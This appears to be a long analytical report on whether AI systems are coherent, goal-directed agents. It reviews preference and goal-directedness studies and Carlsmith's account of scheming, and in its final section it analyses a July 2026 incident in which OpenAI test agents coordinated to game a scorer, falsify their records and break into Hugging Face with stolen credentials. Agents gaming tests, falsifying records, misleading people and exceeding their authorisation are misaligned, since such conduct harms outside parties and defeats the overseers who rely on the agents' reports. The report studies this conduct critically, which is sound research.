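One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused much of the confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* in the ICLR 2026 conference programme still has the old term, but the revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

The second complaint was that the work overstated its results, especially in the blog post. The abstract stressed the settings where larger models were more incoherent, although in most of the experiments they were no less consistent than smaller ones. The researcher who had accepted the complaint about the name also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the work implied for alignment, particularly for superintelligence. A longer reply included an apology for the blog post, which the team had written more hastily than the paper, and a defence of the paper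 itself. The defence was that the experiments show no consistent tendency for larger models to make more coherent errors, and that longer tasks reliably make errors less coherent. The revised post by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent.

They still see the results as evidence that future failures may resemble industrial accidents. Their example is an AI system that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments can't settle this, because something unrelated to the models could produce the same results. Task difficulty is one candidate, since people also make more scattered mistakes on harder tasks. A rising share of variance might therefore reflect the tasks more than the AI. Comparing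 answers to the same question only partly meets this objection.

The two sides also disagreed about training. Hägele and colleagues argue that a language model is not naturally an optimizer, because a system picked at random from all possible systems would have almost no chance of being one. The critique replies that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, yet language models do that very well because companies train them to. It adds that companies are now working hard on systems that can solve difficult problems over long periods. The longer reply accepts the point about English, but answers that companies train models to make fewer errors overall, with no real attempt to change the mix of bias and variance in the remaining errors. That is a fair defence of the measure, but if the errors keep shrinking, the systems get closer to being effective optimizers of whatever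 companies train them to do.

The forecast changes if the objective itself is wrong. The study used tasks with clear right answers, on which the researchers saw no meaningful gap between what training rewarded and what people wanted. Where such a gap exists, they worry that it will come to cause most of the error as models improve, because a more capable model will more reliably do what training rewarded. This is the danger in Grace's example of a system whose sole objective is to maximize a company's revenue. The study is therefore no reason to worry less about goals that developers train into a system by mistake, and Hägele and colleagues say their findings make research on such mistakes relatively more important.

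Deceptive systems are harder to classify. The critique says that the paper practically assumes there are none, because a system that behaved well during testing in order to act later would look friendly while the researchers measured it. The longer reply says that deception counts as bias, since a deceptive system consistently brings about an outcome that nobody intended. The reply is right once the system acts on its hidden aim, because its errors are then biased. The critique is right about the period before that, when the system's only visible errors might be a few random slips and its error-incoherence could be close to 1.

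Error-incoherence also combines failures that have different causes. Suppose an owner tells an AI agent not to delete any customer records, and 300 steps later it deletes some. The agent may have lost track of the instruction, failed to check what was in the files, or remembered the instruction, understood the files and deleted them anyway. One critic proposed telling these apart by repeating the instruction just before the decision, and then by giving the agent an easy way to ask for information. Failures that continue after both changes would point to a problem with the agent's values. The critic expects lost instructions to explain most of the rise in error-incoherence with length, but has not tested this.

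### Scattered errors and conflicting preferences

None of these experiments measured whether a model's preferences conflict. The fruit lover with cyclic preferences might make the same three losing trades every time, so its error-incoherence would be zero even though no utility function fits its preferences. A maximizer with one fixed utility function and an unreliable robot arm might break a different cup on each attempt. Its error-incoherence could be near 1 even though its preferences don't conflict.

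The measure also fails to identify weak pseudo-agents. Grace's house-tidying machine would leave the coats on the floor whenever the wardrobe was locked, so its errors would be as consistent as those of a system that relentlessly pursued a wrong goal.

One of the study's examples is ambiguous for a related reason. When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it switched between two answers on almost every attempt. They chose this example because it was among the most variable in the data. The model may have had conflicting preferences, no preference, or trouble with the question, and its answers would have looked much the same in each case.

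The study counts against the view that current systems fail because they come close to maximizing a wrong goal. Such a system should tend to reach the same kind of wrong result repeatedly, unless varying its behaviour serves the goal, as bluffing does in poker. On long tasks, the models of 2025 often failed in different ways instead. That fits Grace's view that a system can do useful work while falling far short of maximization. The evidence is modest, because a science question gives a model nothing to gain by acquiring money or avoiding shutdown, and a wrong answer need not reflect any goal.

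Consistency within a single run may matter more to the risk argument than consistency between runs. If an agent adopts some harmful aim in one run in 1,000 and pursues it competently to the end, the measure would count nearly all of the resulting error as variance. According to the longer reply, such errors are still preferable because the aims would differ between copies of the system and would be less likely to last. That helps much less if one run can do the damage than if a catastrophe requires many copies to cooperate for a long time. The researchers acknowledge that they did not study whether a model's errors within one run are consistent.

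## Language models given choices and goals: is there one set of preferences inside?

Researchers can test whether a language model's preferences conflict by making it choose between outcomes, which tells them something the scatter of its errors does not. They can also give it a goal and see how steadily it pursues it. The two tests can give different results. An accountant may rank every restaurant in town consistently and never try to own one, and she may work hard on a client's taxes without caring how much he pays. A language model could likewise rank outcomes consistently without the ranking affecting its work, or pursue whatever goal a user types in without having settled preferences of its own.

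### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues made the best-known case that language models have consistent preferences. They collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and showed them in pairs to 23 models. Each model had to pick the outcome it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options.

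They then gave each outcome an average utility and a variance, which allows for choices that differ from one attempt to the next. The predicted chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(mean of x − mean of y) / √(variance of x + variance of y)]

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Suppose a kayak has a mean of 1.6, a horse 0.8 and a parrot 0, each with a variance of 0.32. The gap between kayak and horse is 0.8 and the square root is also 0.8, so the model should pick the kayak in 84 per cent of cases (one standard deviation). It should pick the horse over the parrot equally often, and the kayak over the parrot in 98 per cent of cases. If it usually picked the parrot over the kayak instead, no set of means could fit all three results. The researchers could therefore measure consistency by checking how well the fitted utilities predicted choices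 they had held back.

The predictions got steadily better as models got larger. Cycles also became rarer, falling below 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest models. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. The strongest models in the study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024.

Larger models also fit expected utility theory better in other ways. Their utility for a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models' answers matched their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time.

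Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny such a preference if somebody asked outright. The figure comes from fitting a curve to the utility of saving N people in each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

If, to use invented numbers, one Japanese life had a utility of 2.3 and the American curve had a = 1 and b = 0, ten American lives would match it, because ln(10) is about 2.3. If a were 2, about three would be enough. The exchange rate therefore depends heavily on how steeply the model's utility rises with the number of people, as well as on any bias between countries.

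Larger models ranked outcomes that gave AI coercive power lower than smaller models did, while models of all sizes moderately favoured other kinds of power. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Instrumental convergence would predict this aversion, but the models showed it only in answers to questions, and the researchers did not claim that the models resist actual changes to their preferences.

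### What a forced choice can hide

When two outcomes are close in value, some models always answer "A", or always "B", regardless of which outcome the letter stands for. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as indifference. They average the answers over both orders of presenting the outcomes, which gives a 50–50 preference, and the fitted utilities then predict held-out choices much better.

That is good evidence that the models' choices have more structure than the order effect suggests. But the model might have a preferential gap, like the one between Thornley's egg and wedding album, rather than being indifferent. With only "A" and "B" available, it cannot express such a gap.

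An experimenter could look for preferential gaps by adding a small bonus to one option. If a model chooses 50–50 between a kayak and a horse because it is indifferent, adding $50 to the kayak should tilt its choices toward the kayak by about as much as its utility for $50 predicts. If its choices stay at 50–50, it probably has a preferential gap, and no single utility function fully represents its preferences.

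### The same question inside a different task

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether wording mattered by translating and rephrasing the questions, adding typing errors and changing the labels of the options. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained very similar. These changes left the situation the same, though, so the tests don't show whether the rankings would hold across the many situations in which people use language models.

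In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of outcomes in five contexts. They told each model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or gave it no task. The model reasoned briefly within that task before choosing. The 50 outcomes formed 1,225 pairs, and each model chose 20 times per pair in each context, for 122,500 choices per model.

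The broad order survived. The correlation between rankings in different contexts averaged 0.96, with saving a life above receiving money and receiving money above debt. The finer rankings and the ratios between utilities were much less stable:

| Model | Outcomes that changed rank between some pair of contexts | Median ratio of largest to smallest exchange rate across contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69 |
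| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 |

All the rank changes in the middle column are statistically significant. The most capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the most sensitive to context. When it was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for none of them when it had no task or was writing a news article or a Reddit post. Five models from four developers are too few to establish a trend, but Claude's sensitivity counts against assuming that preferences become more stable as models become more capable.

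Each exchange rate here is a ratio of two utilities, with "no change" set to zero. Small changes in utility can shift such a ratio a lot when the denominator is close to zero. If an outcome's utility rises from 0.1 to 0.2, every rate with that outcome in the denominator halves. This probably explains some of the most extreme shifts, which exceed a factor of 100, but it affects the median much less.

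Random variation doesn't explain the effect of context. In a related experiment, Llama 3.3 70B answered questions such as which of two countries has better "vibes". Changing the task altered its choices significantly in 22 of 60 comparisons. Rewording the questions did so in 3 of 30, and changing the setting that controls randomness did so in 8 of 150.

It is less clear that the models' preferences conflict. A model might follow one rule, such as "write what this audience expects", and still choose differently on Reddit and at school, like the adviser who always picked the meeting place nearest her classroom. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish a change in preferences from a change in the model's estimate of what the user wants. Either way, a safety test run in one context is weak evidence of how the model will behave in another.

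A related problem arises when a model judges on someone else's behalf. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that no single stable utility function, measured in dollars, can reproduce a model's numerical judgments about a person who has described what she wants. Such judgments bear on whether a company can safely let a model shop for its customers, but they are not evidence about the model's own preferences.

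### Outcomes that do not motivate

Even a perfectly stable ranking might have no influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices between policies and its choices about saving the lives of different animals or of people from different nationalities or religious groups. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, so these newer models also had consistent rankings.

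The researchers then told each model that it was in a writing competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model ranked high, and the other named one it ranked low. Three other models judged the two entries without being told which prompt had produced each one. If a model's writing was directed at getting the outcome it preferred, its entry for that outcome should have been better.

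| Comparison | Share of contests won by the first entry |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome vs dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort vs not urged | 76.8% |
| Called "world-class" vs called "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome vs no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome made no reliable difference to how well any of the seven models did on any of four tasks: essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The models had room to improve, since urging them to try harder did improve their work. The sponsor's plans did have some effect, because the models wrote worse when winning would pay for something harmful.

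The models worked about as well for outcomes they ranked low as for those they ranked high, much as the overtrained rats kept pressing for pellets they disliked. A sceptic could say that the models did not believe in the sponsor, or that saving lives in either of two countries is reason enough to write well. The second explanation seems incomplete, because the models also did no better for preferred outcomes than when no outcome was at stake.

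So a model can evaluate outcomes consistently without trying to bring them about. This weakens the argument that the preferences described in *Utility Engineering* make models dangerous, though only for models like these and for a fairly artificial kind of incentive. The evidence doesn't show how hard these models work toward a goal that somebody gives them directly.

### Willingness and ability

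A model that builds a poor tower may be bad at building towers, or it may not be trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance on a whole task with the performance its skills should allow. Unlike maximum-entropy goal-directedness, their measure does not penalize a model for lacking ability:

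goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In the simplest task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure each one any number of times, but the readings are noisy. For a 10-centimetre block, a single reading is typically off by about 1 centimetre, and the average of four readings by about half a centimetre.

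To find out what the model can do, the researchers ask it only to estimate the height of a single block, and they record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 towers. In each simulation, they add errors drawn from that record to the true heights and pick the two blocks that seem tallest. The average height of these towers predicts how well the model would do on the whole task if it measured as carefully as it does when measuring is its only job.

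In an invented example with four blocks, two blocks picked at random make a tower 15 centimetres tall on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 centimetres.

| | Predicted from its skills | Tower it builds | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled but careless model | 16.5 cm | 15.9 cm | 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6 |
| Less skilled but diligent model | 15.8 cm | 15.8 cm | 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 |

The careless model builds the taller tower but uses only 60 per cent of the advantage its skills could give it, while the diligent model does as well as it can.

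Everitt and colleagues ran this task and three harder ones on eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but continued without doing so.

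Models that scored high on one task generally scored high on the others, which suggests that the measure captures something about the model and not just the task. Telling a model to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall but did not eliminate it. Long conversations can also make models perform worse, but this did not fully explain the shortfall in the Gemini models the researchers checked.

The measure assumes that a model uses its full ability on the small tasks. If it doesn't, its predicted result will be too low and its score too high. A low score could also mean either that the model pursues the goal of building the tower only weakly, or that it balances this goal against giving short answers and finishing quickly, which developers may have trained it to do.

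Still, these models often passed up an easy and effective way to do better. That fits Grace's claim that a system can tend toward an outcome without taking every opportunity to promote it. However, the evidence is old for this field, and the researchers had to leave out models that reason at length before answering, because those models kept making up the environment's replies.

### Staying with a goal

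A model may start a task well and then stop pursuing it or drift to something else. To test persistence, Everitt and colleagues had models build a tower that fell down once it reached a certain height. The model could then rebuild it or stop. Except for the Gemini models, models that scored higher on the main tasks also tended to rebuild more.

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned objective. In May 2025 Rauno Arike and colleagues tested for it by giving AI agents a goal in a stock-trading simulation, then exposing them to competing objectives. All the models drifted to some extent. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) in the hardest setting. Drift became more likely as the agents grew more prone to copying patterns from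 their own earlier behaviour. Such drift may therefore come from repetition rather than a change in the agent's preferences.

A model with stable preferences may still drift from a goal. Mazeika and colleagues placed their questions at ten points in long records of software repairs and found that GPT-4o-mini's utilities hardly changed. But the model only answered questions between blocks of text. It did not have to keep working toward one of the outcomes while something else competed for its attention.

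### A map inside the model

All of these tests infer a goal from behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues also looked inside the model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (first released in February 2026). They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, move one square at a time through mazes drawn in text. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and the model could see the whole maze.

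The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not simply relying on a habit such as going right. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

Even when there was no door to unlock, the model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from games that keys matter, and that this association sometimes overrode the stated goal.

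The researchers trained a probe to identify what was in each square of a maze from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It was poor at identifying walls, but its estimates of the goal's position and the model's own position were off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes.

The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the real maze and on the decoded map. The moves were right for the decoded map 82.5 per cent of the time. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded map. Some of the model's errors may therefore come from an inaccurate map rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

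Some of these matches would happen by chance, because in an open space two of the four possible moves often lead toward the goal. On average, about 87 per cent of the model's moves fitted the real maze, a higher share than fitted the decoded map, so the probe must have missed some of the information the model was using.

Another decoder used the model's activity to predict its next ten moves. It got the first move right in 41.5 per cent of cases just before the model began to reason and 66.5 per cent just after the reasoning (guessing would give 25). It got all of the first five moves right in only 7.3 per cent of cases, and did best at this length with activity from before the reasoning. The map also became harder to decode after the reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75 to 60 per cent. The model may keep less information about the map and later moves once it has chosen its next move.

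These results don't show that the decoded map guides the model. When the researchers altered activity in a single layer at the places they had probed, the model's moves did not change. They could change its moves only by altering every layer at once, either where the model reads the maze or just before it answers. Bush and colleagues found stronger evidence in the box-pushing network, which usually followed a plan they inserted.

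When fog hid part of the maze, the model often walked back and forth or headed into known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model from late 2025, made similar mistakes. Both models may simply be bad at using what they have already seen, so their wandering alone doesn't show that they lacked a goal.

### Do the tests agree?

The tests use "goal-directed" in different senses, so they can all be right and still give different verdicts.

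| Test | What it measures | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choices (models of 2024) | Consistent evaluation of outcomes | Strong in large models |
| Choices within different tasks (2026) | Whether that evaluation survives a change of context | In outline, but not in detail |
| Writing for a preferred outcome (2026) | Whether the ranking motivates work | No sign of it |
| Block towers (spring 2025) | Use of available abilities for a given goal | Usually incomplete |
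| Stock trading (2025) | Persistence under competing pressures | Good in the best model, imperfect in all |
| Mazes (2026) | Pursuit of a given goal, and its fit with a decoded map | Good in easy mazes, with distractions |

GPT-4o was tested on both the forced choices and the block towers. It had a fairly consistent ranking of outcomes and could build towers almost perfectly when it only had to follow instructions. But it did no better than other models when it also had to plan the towers, so its goal-directedness score was lower. Its consistent ranking did not come with full effort toward a goal. This is only one model, and the two studies may have used different versions of it. Nobody has run all six tests on a single current model to find out whether the different kinds of goal-directedness increase together.

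### A goal slot or a tangle

*Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, describes two kinds of mind that could produce such results. In a clean mind, a "goal slot" holds the system's goals and a separate "goal-pursuing engine" works out how to achieve them, so changing the contents of the slot redirects the whole engine. In a messy mind, goals, beliefs, skills and habits are tangled together, so changing one disturbs the others.

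Carlsmith puts humans in between. People can reason about how to do an unfamiliar task, as if they had a general engine, but they also grab a cookie because they walk past the jar. Carlsmith imagines two equally able workers at a factory farm. One loves animals and wants to give his wages to an animal charity, while the other enjoys the work. The animal lover will probably do the job worse, however hard he tries, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals.

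A clean mind with the measured utilities in its slot should have written better essays for the outcomes it preferred, but Zhou and Ackerman found no such effect. The slot might instead hold the user's request, which would explain why the models improved when urged to and why their choices varied with the task. But it wouldn't explain why models were drawn to the useless key or skipped measurements, which look more like habits competing with the request. So the evidence favours a fairly messy mind, though none of these experiments looked for a slot directly.

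Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens, which raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. If the training had changed only its answers to "A" or "B" questions, its open-ended choices should not have followed the new ranking implied by those answers. After training, the open-ended choices matched the top option in the new ranking in 30 per cent of cases. Before training, they had matched the top option in the old ranking in 36.6 per cent. This is what one would expect if the two kinds of answer draw on a common source, but the link was weak both before and after training, and the model was small.

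A messy mind can still seek power, as humans do. But Carlsmith thinks scheming may require cleaner goal-directedness than ordinary helpfulness does, because a schemer has to behave well only while this serves a further aim, and stop when it no longer does. A model that helps people largely out of trained habit would have to bring those habits under the control of a plan before it could scheme.

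## The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

Grace described what the world might look like if the gaps in the risk argument are real. AI systems would seem to be trying to do things, but they would rarely do anything shocking, because they would follow the pattern of behaviour their designers gave them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked to. The incident is a useful test of her description because the agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and outside researchers were able to study it.

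### A test that many agents could not pass

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of secret text as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI calls what happened "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations".

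*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report.

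Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the required way, which the test's designers had not intended. On 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a request for help in a software store that the agents shared. Others found it and replied, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret text for any task without breaking into the target. About 1,200 agents eventually used the store as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

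The agents could have submitted that text and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had got it. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that a scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had got the text the wrong way. They therefore spent days trying to defeat this supposed check by swapping the targets for easier ones, interfering with the scorer and falsifying their own records.

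The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. About 700 agents took part, using leaked credentials and security flaws to get into the company's systems. Roughly 95 per cent of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

### How the investigators inferred a motive

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

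Part of the evidence is circumstantial. The agents could already generate the secret text, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would not have helped them much. In the day and a half before the attack, they had used the board mostly to find ways to fool the evaluation.

The rest of the evidence is the agents' written reasoning. The investigators took 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had an AI model label every reason for joining that it found in their transcripts. An agent could have several reasons.

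| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI model also picked a main motive for each agent. It chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. These two motives are hard to separate, because an agent might read another agent's record to find out how the scorer had treated it. So the first account of the motive was incomplete rather than simply wrong.

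The figures are uncertain because the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and the model that produced the labels, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what drives its behaviour. But these agents wrote openly about cheating, so they don't seem to have been trying to make themselves look good.

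Many of the agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help. One agent that became an important coordinator reasoned that old logs might contain something new, and that it had a large budget left for searching them.

### The agents that did not join

Of the 1,200 agents, 700 joined the attack, but few of the other 500 appear to have declined. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that were active at the time and had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90 per cent of these joined, so at most 53 stayed out. The other 450 or so non-participants had presumably stopped running before the attack or reached the board later.

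The investigators say little about what the 53 or fewer agents were doing. A small fraction of the agents on the board kept to their own tasks. One refused to take part after it recognised another agent's uploads as malicious. Others took part but refused some actions. One of these kept using stolen credentials but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

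Even less is known about the agents that never reached the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that reached it were at most 6 per cent. They were not a random sample, because the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks. OpenAI chose most of the transcripts it gave the investigators by searching for agents that had used the board, so the investigators could learn little from them about how the others behaved.

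### Serious harm from a narrow aim

The incident supports Jenner and Treutlein's claim that a system pursuing a hard enough objective will find strange new routes to it, whatever its inner workings. The agents' objective was only to pass a test and had no importance beyond the run, but it still led to a break-in at another company. In a blog post, OpenAI described the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks, which fits agents that were pursuing a passing score instead of the test's purpose.

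These agents searched for new ways to bring about an outcome, which weak pseudo-agents never do. They also understood that they were going beyond their instructions. One noted that attacking outside infrastructure was not part of its task, then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The agents' narrow aim also gave them a use for resources with much wider applications, which is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. Two-thirds of the sampled agents were interested in shared infrastructure or credentials, and some reasoned that general capabilities would help the whole group. Like the divided company that kept collecting revenue, the agents did not need one agreed goal, because they could all use access to Hugging Face for different reasons.

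Agents had done similar things on ordinary tasks, where such behaviour is less expected than in a hacking test with safeguards off. OpenAI reports that on 8 May an agent without internet access could not reach the files it needed to complete a spreadsheet, so it tried to get access by attacking the same software store. Four days later another agent, which needed a missing protein file, left a note there asking other agents to upload it.

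These earlier episodes also complicate the argument, because the research model went through training while an improvised message board and unintended internet access were available. By July it may have been repeating something that had worked in training rather than inventing a route. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings, which could explain why they followed one another's requests. Learned patterns like these fit Grace's picture, although she imagined designers supplying them on purpose.

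### Short of a drive for control

On the other reading, the agents behaved like pseudo-agents with limited interests. The two most common reasons in the table concern the test, and the AI model that labelled the transcripts picked one of them as the main motive for about 90 per cent of the sampled agents. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw where agents discussed falsifying their records, the purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not people. The agents did sometimes mislead people in other ways, such as by giving malicious uploads innocent descriptions.

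One of the busiest coordinators sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the target programs, and seemed to lose interest when they found none. An agent whose aim was limited to its task should behave this way, but the transcript ends soon afterwards, so the coordinator may simply have run out of budget.

The agents also passed up at least one opportunity that might have worked. One agent had somebody's email credentials and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to request access. It asked the board for permission, and another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. The agent that objected had the same name as the one that found the Hugging Face credentials and developed the first successful attack. The simpler explanation seems to be a learned rule against tricking people, with no equally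 strong rule against breaking into their computers, though a utility maximizer could also carry out the attack and reject the email if it expected the email to do more harm than good.

The agents also didn't consistently protect themselves. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their run or ruin their chance of passing, because the results would help the others. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

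This is evidence against a general drive for self-preservation, but not against maximization. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and can give up that chance to raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each (these numbers are invented). An agent that values only its own success should refuse, but one that values every success equally should accept, because it gives up 0.02 expected passes to gain 3.

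Another agent dropped a risky experiment shortly before submitting its answer. It estimated that the experiment had less than a 5 per cent chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20 per cent chance of spoiling its own result. This agent had better prospects than the volunteers, so a single way of weighing costs and benefits could explain both its decision and theirs. A different agent wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget but that fairness told it to go ahead, which sounds more like a conflict between drives.

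The main weakness of this reading is that the agents did not stop on their own. Early on 12 July many of them, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same time, probably because something outside shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Other agents then gained administrator access to OpenAI's software store, and the compromise of OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July, the end of the period the investigators could examine. The independent evidence therefore doesn't show where the agents would have stopped if nobody had interfered.

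### Grace's predictions in 2026

Grace's first description only partly fits the incident. The agents clearly seemed to be trying to do something. But her imagined Walmart system stays within a narrow idea of its job, while these agents knew the limits of theirs, discussed them at length and then looked for ways around them.

Whether AI systems "rarely" do anything shocking depends on how many tasks they perform. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat. Dozens could still be a tiny share of all the tasks agents perform, but nobody can calculate that share without knowing the total number of tasks and how many incidents went unnoticed.

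According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack "a major warning shot".

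Her second description, of an economy where most demand is for systems like the GPT and DALL-E of 2022, seems to fit 2026 less well. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in one set of experiments, many of them for several days. Internal tests do not measure market demand, and the main model was not for sale. But a company would have little reason to test agents on this scale if it expected customers to want only systems that turn an input into an output.

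### How to tell the two readings apart

Both readings are compatible with what happened in July. They differ over what the agents would have done after getting what they wanted, or with more power at their disposal. Researchers could investigate this by recreating the situation in a realistic simulation and changing one thing at a time:

- They could tell some agents the truth about the scorer. Agents that only want to pass should submit the secret text and stop, while agents with a broader drive should continue to gather access.
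- They could offer access that is valuable in general but useless for the test, and see whether the agents take it.
- They could have a person order the agents to stop halfway through. An agent that treats the order as one more obstacle is much more dangerous than one that obeys.
- They could compare agents with possible and impossible tasks, and models trained with and without a message board.

For now, nobody can run these experiments on the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and says its own researchers cannot use it. Wijk and colleagues could not query it either. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions that bear most directly on the choice between the two readings: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

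The 700 agents' decisions to join were far from independent, because nearly all the agents were copies of one model and they read one another's messages. Their number therefore adds less evidence than 700 independent decisions would. The incident shows that agents with a narrow aim can do serious harm without permission. It doesn't show how often they will, since researchers studied this group because it had done something alarming. To estimate that, researchers would need to give similar tasks to models from several developers and count both the groups that stay within their instructions and those that don't.
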